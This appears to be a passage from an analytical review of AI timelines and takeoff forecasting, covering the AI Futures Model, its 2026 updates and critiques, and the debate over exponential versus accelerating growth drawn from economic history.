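
The idea-production equation has no upper limit on the speed of progress, so it implies that enough researchers could double software efficiency in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. No number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, usually several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, and some, such as training runs, can take three months or more.

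Better tools can raise the limit. Trammell's example is software that lets many AI agents work as a team. The outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve:

| How fast the limit rises | Result, if r is above 1 |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | The explosion happens as in the standard model |
| Faster than the technology itself, but slower than research effort | It still happens, but more slowly |
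| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

We can learn little from past data about which row applies, because a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how much more progress the larger groups make. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly. Easier coordination would allow a large one-time jump, but there would still be a limit.

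An acceleration can also stop because AI runs out of things to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which research can make at most twice as efficient. Or AI may be good at improving only one part of the training process. If that part accounts for half the cost, eliminating its cost would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI can improve the other parts too.

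### Models that include the wider economy

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model uses the same equation for software and chips. In this model, better software and more computing power increase effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. AI then contributes to further research, and investors spend more on chips as AI becomes more useful.

GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, links AI development to the whole economy in a similar way. Spending on AI increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. According to Tadepalli, GATE sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, so tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Growth can still accelerate for a long time because AI keeps automating these tasks.

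These models relax the assumption of fixed compute. If AI makes companies richer, they can buy more chips for experiments, which can keep progress accelerating even when software research alone would slow down. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic feedback to be slower than the software feedback, because chip factories and data centers take years to build, while a company can use better software almost at once.

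### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the idea-production equation to argue for a slowdown. They assume that experiment compute is the only input to software research, so R = E. That rules out an explosion driven by software alone, because extra AI researchers make no difference. They also assume that time horizon is a power of effective compute, with an exponent γ. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

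growth rate of horizon = γ·(1 + λ/β)·growth rate of compute.

The 1 stands for larger training runs, and the λ/β stands for the better software that comes from more experiments. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

To check the assumption about horizons, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the software was the same and only the training compute varied. Horizon grew roughly as a power of training compute, with an exponent γ of about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the check covered only two families, and the gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models.

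Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI with a 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon would come seven years later than on the trend line. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays are longer still, and the one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

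Whether these delays are realistic depends largely on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If σ is close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, leaving out labor is reasonable. If it is 2.58, the forecast stops being valid once AI can do most of the research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a Cobb-Douglas version for OpenAI, with a labor weight of about 0.67 and λ/β of about 0.95. In that version, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation assumes that human staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. If AI did all their work on fixed compute, the same numbers would give an effective r of about 0.64. Progress could speed up sharply at first but would then slow unless compute kept growing.

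## How did the forecasters rebuild their model?

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its timelines models and its takeoff forecast with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It follows one leading company from the present to superintelligence. The first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff while using 5% of its computing power. This milestone is easier to reach than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to work 30 times faster than the best engineer.

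### From coding to superintelligence

The model measures AI ability by effective compute. Training compute follows a projection, while software efficiency, S, grows according to a version of the idea-production equation:

(dS/dt)/S = T·X·S^(−β).

X is the rate at which the company completes experiments, and it depends on coding labor and experiment compute. T is research taste, or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

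The forecasters first need to know how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model set such requirements by comparison with the human brain. The AI Futures Model instead extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon that the forecasters think an automated coder needs. If an AI is 12 doublings short of that horizon and each doubling requires tripling effective compute, the total increase is 3^12, or about 530,000-fold. If the first doubling requires tripling it but each later one takes 10% less than the one before on a logarithmic scale, the total is only about 2,700-fold. The shape of the curve therefore determines how much more effective compute an automated coder requires, but doesn't directly affect the pace of research.

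In the rebuilt model, research speeds up because AI does more and more of the coding. But ten times as many coders working in parallel count as only about three times as much labor, and coding labor can't easily replace experiment compute. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.87, so even unlimited coding labor would speed up research by a finite factor. The forecasters' 90% interval for that factor runs from 2 to about 200. They also expect growth in compute and staff to slow, which works against the acceleration.

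After automating coding, AI has to automate research taste. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the taste of the company's best human researcher and makes all the human researchers unnecessary. Lifland assumed that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as a median one. In the model, AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations in taste whenever effective compute grows tenfold, and each standard deviation multiplies what a researcher gets out of an experiment by about 1.5. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so the company's average taste rises slowly until most people rely on the AI's judgment.

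Once AI does all the research, progress depends mainly on research taste, because a shortage of compute for experiments limits how much extra coding helps. The simulation continues to a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence. This takes months in some runs, but in others the acceleration fades and the company has to wait for more compute.

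A survey of 12 people roughly supported the rule for taste within the human range, but the model extends it much further, where it is very speculative. At nine standard deviations above the median, an AI would get about 45 times as much out of each experiment as a median researcher, and nobody can check whether that level of taste is possible.

### The taste-only singularity

AI Futures Project asks whether better taste could keep progress accelerating after full automation, without more compute or further help from coding. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity if each doubling of AI's research uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software research) would then take less time than the last.

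Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency multiplies taste by 2^m. With X fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β), so growth accelerates if m is larger than β. Doubling the uplift takes 1/m doublings of S, which gives a doubling ratio of

2^(β/m − 1).

Lifland's median values are m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, for a ratio of about 1.2. In the median case there is no taste-only singularity, and each doubling of the uplift takes 20% longer than the last. This is closer to the threshold than it sounds, because one doubling of the uplift takes about four doublings of software efficiency, each taking only about 5% longer than the one before.

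Because the inputs are uncertain, successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model, where the ratio was about 0.7. The new median is less aggressive mainly because taste improves more slowly. The forecasters estimated its rate of improvement from how fast AIs had passed through the human range on various other measures.

Early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur in the same simulations. Among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the AI 2027 model did. Some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone, and the forecasters also assumed that AIs that improve quickly at coding will improve quickly at taste. Kokotajlo is not sure this correlation is right. If full automation comes late, companies will have accumulated far more computing power, which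 could make the takeoff extremely fast.

A fast takeoff can happen without a taste-only singularity, because the company's compute keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance in less than three years.

### Where the five years came from

With all of Lifland's inputs at their medians, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old time-horizon model to December 2031 in the new one. AI Futures Project breaks down the difference roughly as follows:

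| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Updated inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |

Very little of this delay came from new measurements. About seven months of it came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted, a figure that excludes a strong 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the rest came from changes in how the forecasters thought AI research works. The delay is also measured from the superexponential version of the old model. The exponential version already gave September 2028, and the delay from that date is only three and a quarter years.

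The two-year item has three causes. The interpolation bug made AI too helpful too early. The forecasters had also chosen an interpolation that would have been more optimistic than the new model even without the bug, and they had made a mistake about diminishing returns.

In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research and then never improved again, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. But faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose that software efficiency has been growing steadily because the company keeps increasing its research effort, and AI then doubles the output of that effort once and for all. By the time the company's own effort has doubled n more times, the idea-production equation gives a growth rate of

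2^(n+1)/(2^(n+1) − 1)

times the old rate:

| Later doublings of the company's own effort | Growth rate in the old model | Growth rate with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1.33 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 1.14 times |
| 3 | 2 times | 1.07 times |

The company's software ends up 2^(1/β) times as efficient as it would have been without AI, or about nine times with Lifland's β, but growth returns almost to its old rate. Growth stays above that rate only if AI's contribution keeps rising. Lifland's May 2025 update had already addressed the problem, but the five-year comparison starts from the April version.

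### What the horizon curve is worth

The new model still depends heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, including his median doubling time at that point of 5.5 months, an exponential curve delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. He also found that an exponential curve with the recent doubling time of about four months gives 2030, four years earlier. Someone who rejects the superexponential curve can therefore still expect an automated coder quite soon if the recent pace lasts.

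In December, Kokotajlo doubted that the speed-up in AI progress would last. He thought companies had probably caused it by rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and gets rewards for success. They couldn't keep scaling reinforcement learning so fast once it took up most of their training compute. He thought it possible but unlikely that the speed-up was instead the start of the rise toward an infinite horizon.

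In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa criticised the forecasters' dependence on the curve. Kwa found that changing only the setting for how quickly time-horizon doublings get easier could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this setting.

Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons at all. Its central equation is

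dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α·C^ζ·S^(1−β),

where L is human labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so they get through them 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If AI does half the tasks, that factor is 2, and at 99% it is 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute help. The share f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute and never quite reaches 100%.

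In this model, AI can do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Kwa reached this date without complete automation, a separate boost from superhuman taste, or the disputed superexponential curve for time horizons. In the sample runs, software efficiency grows very fast but subexponentially.

Kwa's model is weaker as a confirmation of the AI Futures Model, because Kwa took the inputs partly from other timelines models and partly from asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the work. Kwa assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year in January 2026, toward the upper end of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Kwa also thinks the model would be hard to test on past data, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

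### Measurements, guesses and judgment

Some of the inputs to the AI Futures Model have data behind them, but several of the most important ones do not:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and doubling time | METR's measurements, with judgment about which period to extend |
| Growth of compute and staff | Projections that assume a slowdown |
| How quickly AI's taste improves | Past progress through the human range on other measures |
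| How quickly horizon doublings get easier | Guess |
| Horizon required for an automated coder | Guess |
| Speed-up from unlimited coding labor | Guess, with a very wide range |

Kokotajlo said in December that he didn't know whether an automated coder would need a one-month horizon at 80% reliability or a 100-year horizon. He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, but there was no good series of measurements.

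The forecasters then adjusted the model's output by hand. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the AI 2027 forecast and felt that events had justified it. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

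Lifland adjusted the takeoff in the other direction. He raised the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model ignores that AI could speed up chip production and the wider economy. According to AI Futures Project, by January 2026 his median for an automated coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, while his median for TED-AI was about 1.5 years earlier. His adjustments therefore shortened the gap between the two medians by about three years.

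Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range, giving TED-AI a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still not existing in 2050. He felt intuitively that an automated coder was less than five years away. He mostly deferred to the model, although he didn't trust it much and trusted its takeoff speeds even less.

### Earlier dates in 2026

The forecasters planned to update their views every quarter. These are their medians for an automated coder after adjustments, with 80% intervals for August:

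| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

Brendan Halstead, who also works on the model, published his own forecast for the first time in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

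In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements that showed a steeper trend, and new models had continued at the fast pace that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or at most six months at his new doubling time. He made this judgment about what horizons mean at the same time as he raised his estimate of how fast they were growing, so a reader who sees only the new date can't tell how much of the shift came from data.

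The forecasters also checked their dates against the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would put an automated coder in 2028. By July 2026, later data had raised the figure to about 75%, which would move the date to mid-2027. This check slows the whole scenario by a constant factor, so it still relies on the acceleration the scenario assumes for later years.

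### Replacing the time horizon

By August, the forecasters had found two alternatives to the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the most weight to coding uplift, because the required horizon and the shape of the horizon curve are both so uncertain. It still gives some weight to time horizons.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, which is AI's own contribution, grows exponentially. If u is the present uplift, U the uplift at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, and d the doubling time, the wait is

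d·log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows what matters:

| Inputs | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Automated coder requires an uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| Present uplift is only 1.2 | 33 months |
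| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 30 months |

The required uplift matters much less here than the required horizon did in the old exponential calculation, where the forecasters' medians differed by a factor of about 80. This is an improvement, but uplift is harder to measure than time horizons, and the evidence on both its present level and its growth comes partly from AI companies' surveys of their own staff. The survey figures implied about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose five because researchers he respects thought that uplift was growing more slowly.

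One reader of AI Futures Project's blog objected that making programmers faster is different from replacing them, because the company may still need someone to plan the system however much AI speeds them up. The reply was that AI is taking over the coding gradually, so uplift indicates how close it is to doing everything. That seems reasonable as long as AI takes over the planning at a similar pace, but a shortage of good planning could make the uplift trend level off.

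In the full model, uplift grows faster than exponentially as AI approaches complete automation. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling slightly above 100%, so the share eventually reaches 100% instead of only approaching it. According to AI Futures Project, the trend in uplift stays close to exponential until AI nears complete automation, so the assumption about acceleration matters less than it did for time horizons.

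The forecasters used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the revenue of a company that had just built an automated coder. The leading company's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and they extrapolated from that relationship. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. The forecasters tried to allow for these factors by assuming that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold.

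All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because each method only sets the ability that an automated coder requires, and the same simulation then determines when AI reaches it. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously biased them. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

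Two other changes in August had opposite effects on the speed of takeoff. The model now includes the time a company needs to retrain its AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But unpublished tests by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's taste was improving faster than expected. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of a top researcher's advantage over a median one from 3.7 to 4. In the December formula, with β unchanged, these two revisions would make each doubling take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. With Kokotajlo's figure of 3 for the improvement in taste, each doubling would be shorter than the last, so the disagreement about taste is enough to determine whether the median case contains a taste-only singularity.

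In August the forecasters also clarified that, in giving their dates, they assume companies go as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention to slow them down. Their earlier supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had already been assuming there would be none.

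## Should constant relative growth be the default assumption?

Like its predecessor, the rebuilt model requires an assumption about the shape of the time-horizon curve, and that assumption can affect the forecast more than most of the others. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* uses the model's default settings and puts superintelligence in July 2034 if each doubling takes 8% less progress than the last, but after 2045 if every doubling takes the same amount. Several critics think forecasters should assume constant relative growth unless they have strong evidence against it.

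### Why the starting assumption matters

Early data can barely distinguish exponential from superexponential growth. With AI 2027's first doubling of 4.5 months, three doublings take 13.5 months if the doubling time is constant and 12.2 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. METR's error bars of about a factor of two amount to one doubling, or 4.5 months of progress, so a 1.3-month difference is too small to detect. The difference grows to almost 16 months after ten doublings, but by then the forecast is no longer much use.

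When the data are this weak, a forecaster's conclusion stays close to the initial belief, or prior. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect: multiply the prior odds by the number of times better one hypothesis predicts the data than the other. Suppose the data favor acceleration by 1.5 to 1. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which become 1.5 to 9, or 14%. Stronger evidence would narrow the disagreement, but slowly:

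| Prior for acceleration | After evidence of 1.5 to 1 | After evidence of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 34% |
| 10% | 14% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

Forecasters differ about as much as the top and bottom rows. Hilton thinks it unreasonable to give more than about 5% to a superexponential curve fitted to METR's measurements, while Lifland gives about 90% to superexponential growth in time horizons. Moving someone from 5% to 90% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 171 to 1. They disagree less than these numbers suggest, because Hilton objects only to inferring acceleration from present data, and Lifland mostly agreed about how little those data show. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four curve shapes and says "Your priors rule here."

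### The case for an exponential default

An exponential curve has two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate, and AI 2027's curve adds a third, the doubling ratio. Extra parameters always let a curve follow noisy data more closely, so statisticians accept one only if it clearly improves the fit. By one common rule, the Akaike information criterion, the best superexponential curve would have to make the data at least 2.7 times as likely as the best exponential curve does. Hilton, who judged METR's graph only by eye, found the straight line reasonably good and saw nothing to justify the extra parameter.

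Simplicity alone doesn't single out the exponential, though. Linear growth also needs two numbers, and so does the simplest hyperbolic curve,

x = 1/(c·(T − t)),

where T is the date of the singularity. Anyone who prefers the exponential to these two must have some other reason.

Hilton's other reason is that trends in complicated measures fluctuate. The time horizon depends on many things, such as computing power, algorithms and the choice of tasks, and any of them can speed up the trend for a while. Hilton thinks reinforcement learning did this after 2024, because companies could scale it up very quickly from a low starting point. A new technique might cause another temporary speed-up, but the steepness of the current one is no evidence of how often they occur. Hilton would therefore extrapolate an exponential trend with wide error bars, using the last year of data to forecast one year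 ahead and the last five years to forecast five.

Forecasters can use this method without believing that the growth rate is constant. They can accept that the rate changes, as long as they don't assume the change will continue. If growth is accelerating, though, their forecasts will always be too low, and the error will be larger the further ahead they forecast.

A third argument is that exponentials are common in nature, while superexponentials are rare and brief. The physicist who made it, in a comment on AI Futures Project's blog, wanted to call superexponential growth "unphysical". The chain reaction in an imploding nuclear bomb is superexponential for a moment, but the bomb still releases a finite amount of energy. Another reader added the example of a massive star's collapsing core. The forecasters agreed that exponentials are much more common in general, but they didn't accept that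 METR's trend is one of them.

How much weight to give the general frequency of exponential growth depends on why it is common. Roodman finds an explanation in von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday*, the 1960 paper that predicted an infinite human population in November 2026. If two colonies of bacteria each double every hour, their combined population does too, so exponential growth doesn't require the parts of a system to interact. People, however, compete for food, which slows growth as their numbers rise, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. Both interactions make the growth rate depend on the size of the population.

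AI research is clearly an interacting system, since better AI helps researchers build still better AI and each discovery leaves fewer easy ones. The number of exponential processes in nature is therefore weak evidence about how AI will progress. These interactions aren't an argument for acceleration either, because they push in opposite directions.

### Is the exponential the maximum-entropy choice?

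The physicist also called the exponential the trend with maximal entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Under the principle of maximum entropy, a forecaster chooses the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what is known, because any other choice would add information the forecaster doesn't have.

If all we know about a positive quantity is its average, the maximum-entropy choice is the exponential distribution. Despite its name, this distribution doesn't describe growth over time. It describes how likely different values are, such as the waiting times between random events. The physicist offered no derivation for growth.

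To get a trend from the principle, one first has to choose a variable and state some constraints on it. Suppose we know the average yearly change in the variable and the variance of those changes, and nothing else. The maximum-entropy distribution then treats every year alike, so the expected path of the variable is a straight line. What that line means for growth depends on the variable. Say that x rises from 1 to 2 in the first year and we take this as the average change:

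| Variable | Start | Year 1 | Expected in year 2 | x in year 2 | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Linear |
| log₂ x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Exponential |
| 1/x | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Infinite | Hyperbolic |

The same principle gives all three kinds of growth from the same observation. There may be a good reason to work with the logarithm, such as shocks to AI progress tending to be proportional to its level. But that reason would itself support exponential growth, and appealing to entropy would add no further support.

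### When does growth stay constant?

Economists have found a constant growth rate hard to explain, even though it may not seem like an assumption at all. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reviews decades of attempts. In most theories that try to explain technological progress, growth is exponential only if some parameter has an exact value.

The idea-production equation from earlier shows the problem:

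(dA/dt)/A = k·R^λ·A^(−β).

If research effort R is fixed, A grows at a constant rate only when β is exactly zero. Growth fades if β is positive and explodes if it is negative. Economists call this objection to assuming constant growth the linearity critique, because dA/dt has to be exactly proportional to A. The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models needs an exact condition like this to produce constant growth. Davidson notes that the proof does not rule out a mechanism that keeps the parameter at the required value.

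Near misses matter less than the critique suggests, at least for a while. Suppose technology first grows at 2% a year, so that it doubles in 35 years:

| β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth rate after ten doublings | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5% longer | 1.4% | Fades |
| 0 | The same | 2% | Stays constant |
| −0.05 | 3.4% shorter | 2.8% | Infinite after about 1,000 years |

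Ten doublings take 300 to 410 years here, so all three economies would look roughly exponential for generations. The critique is more serious when β is far from zero, as it seems to be for AI software, where Lifland's median in the AI Futures Model is 0.315.

Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids the difficulty by letting technology improve at a fixed rate that the model doesn't explain. Roodman comments that in models of this type, steady growth appears only when economists assume it. A 2020 model by Pietro Peretto does better because it explains why growth stays steady. Research would otherwise accelerate, but new companies keep entering the market and spread the research budget more thinly, at just the rate that keeps growth steady. Davidson finds some of the model's implications implausible, including that the number of companies would have to grow faster than the population and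 that a ban on new companies would make output infinite in a finite time. Still, the model slightly raised Davidson's expectation that some balancing pressure keeps long-run growth exponential.

The best-known answer to the critique is semi-endogenous growth, the theory behind Charles Jones's 1995 model, in which exponentially growing research effort makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The theory doesn't need a returns parameter to have an exact value, but it does need research effort to keep growing at a constant rate, which is hard to guarantee. According to Roodman, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and the United Nations expects world population growth to slow further this century. The theory therefore predicts that constant growth won't continue. Davidson gives it about a 75% chance of being the right explanation for recent growth,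 and concludes that growth will probably slow without advanced AI.

The same reasoning applies to AI, where computing power and research staff have both grown exponentially. If that growth slows, the natural default becomes slower-than-exponential progress. If AI begins to supply the research labor, the default may be faster-than-exponential progress. Extending the past exponential trend assumes that the inputs will keep growing as before.

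### Constant on which scale?

Anyone who assumes constant relative growth by default also has to specify what is growing. One argument in the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is that the same AI progress is exponential on METR's measure and hyperbolic on one that compares AI with people at each task length. If so, assuming constant relative growth on METR's measure implies accelerating relative growth on the other.

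*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no current measure of ability has a natural unit. If so, we can't yet settle this question by finding the true scale of ability. For example, if ability were proportional to the time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance over Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 was over having no AI at all, which few people would accept.

The choice of curve is still meaningful even though ability has no natural unit. A forecaster who needs to know when the time horizon will reach one year can ask how the horizon grows without defining "ability". But it makes little sense to call the exponential neutral if a change of units turns it into a different kind of curve.

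### Who has the burden of proof?

Those who treat constant growth as the default usually expect only those who disagree to defend their view. Lifland, for instance, is expected to explain why each doubling of task length should get easier. But constant growth is also a substantive claim about how skills work, since it implies that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes exactly as much progress as going from one minute to two. Hilton is unusual in giving a theory for this claim, based on how often an AI in training gets feedback.

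People can just as easily place the burden of proof elsewhere. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander places it on anyone who says AI progress will stop before some frightening level. He says they should either model what will stop it or explain why they expect the trend to end so soon. An economist who knows only the last ten thousand years of world output might demand an explanation from anyone who expects growth to stop accelerating. It would be fairer to ask everyone for reasons and to express the result as probabilities.

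### Ten thousand years of economic growth

The world economy provides the longest record of growth, and its growth rate has risen over most of that record. By Davidson's figures, annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

Von Foerster and two colleagues explained the pattern in population by proposing that the growth rate rises with the number of people. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the idea to population estimates going back a million years. In his model, more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so growth speeds up. Kremer also compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE. In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as they had by initial population, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The result fits Kremer's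 theory, although the regions with more people also had more land and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

In 2000, Robin Hanson instead described two million years of output as the sum of several exponential curves with different growth rates, whose successive takeoffs correspond to early toolmaking, farming and industry. Total growth can accelerate even though each curve grows at a constant rate, because the fastest curve starts out too small to notice and eventually dominates. For example, if one sector of size 100 grows by 1% a year and another of size 1 grows by 10%, the whole economy grows by 1.1% in the first year, by 5.5% in year 54, when the sectors are equal, and by 9.8% in year 100. If history continues this way, Hanson expects another mode of growth with a doubling time of days. On this view, the assumption of constant relative growth is right most of the time but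 badly wrong during transitions between modes.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits the most careful version of the hyperbolic model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, the growth rate rises with output, and random shocks represent events such as the Black Death. In the preferred fit, the growth rate is proportional to output to the power of 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Most of the historical output figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulations. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

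Roodman gives an example of why growth would accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. If the first three double, output doubles, because there are now two copies of everything. If technology doubles too, output doubles again, because all the workers can use the same new ideas at once. Output is now 4, so the economy can invest four times as much. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

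The fit is still less convincing than it looks. Scholars have very little evidence about ancient economies, and Roodman quotes a standard source of population figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." He estimates output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying a population of 4 million by a subsistence income of $400 per person. Until about 1800 the output series is mostly a population series, so it adds little independent support to the population studies.

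The model also fails to predict the largest change in the record. When Roodman predicted each figure by fitting the model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions, while growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. On a curve with Roodman's exponent that reaches infinity in 2047, the doubling that ended in 2019 should have taken about 13 years, but it took 19. Hanson's account, or a single step at the industrial revolution, fits the 19th-century jump better than smooth acceleration does. Davidson thinks the ancient data are too uncertain to decide between these explanations.

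Roodman's model gives odds of 10^69 to 1 that output, starting from its 2019 level, will eventually become infinite. Infinite output is impossible, so this is a good warning about probabilities that assume the shape of the curve is right, because they leave out the chance that the model is wrong.

### Why did the acceleration stop?

Since about 1900, output per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report attributes this to a change around 1880, when richer people began to have fewer children. Before then, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. Afterwards, more output made people richer instead of increasing their number, which ended this feedback loop.

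A comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* makes the same point against Roodman. Kremer's original relationship fits well until about two centuries ago and then fails, which the comment calls the natural fate of models of early growth. Kremer had adjusted the model to let births fall as incomes rise. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson agrees that the most plausible theories predict no acceleration after 1880, but the same theories allow growth to accelerate again if more output again produces more workers.

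AI could provide those workers. If AI systems can replace human labor in research and production, a richer economy can build more of them, which will produce more ideas. Davidson finds that many ordinary growth models then predict acceleration, and concludes that world growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Acceleration may instead have stopped because returns to research diminish steeply. Davidson investigated this and thinks the fall in births matters more, but remains uncertain.

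In the economic record, growth accelerated while rising output increased the number of people who have ideas, and stopped accelerating when it no longer did. Whether AI progress should accelerate therefore depends on how fully AI can replace researchers and on what else limits their work. Neither world history nor the past century of constant growth is enough to determine this.

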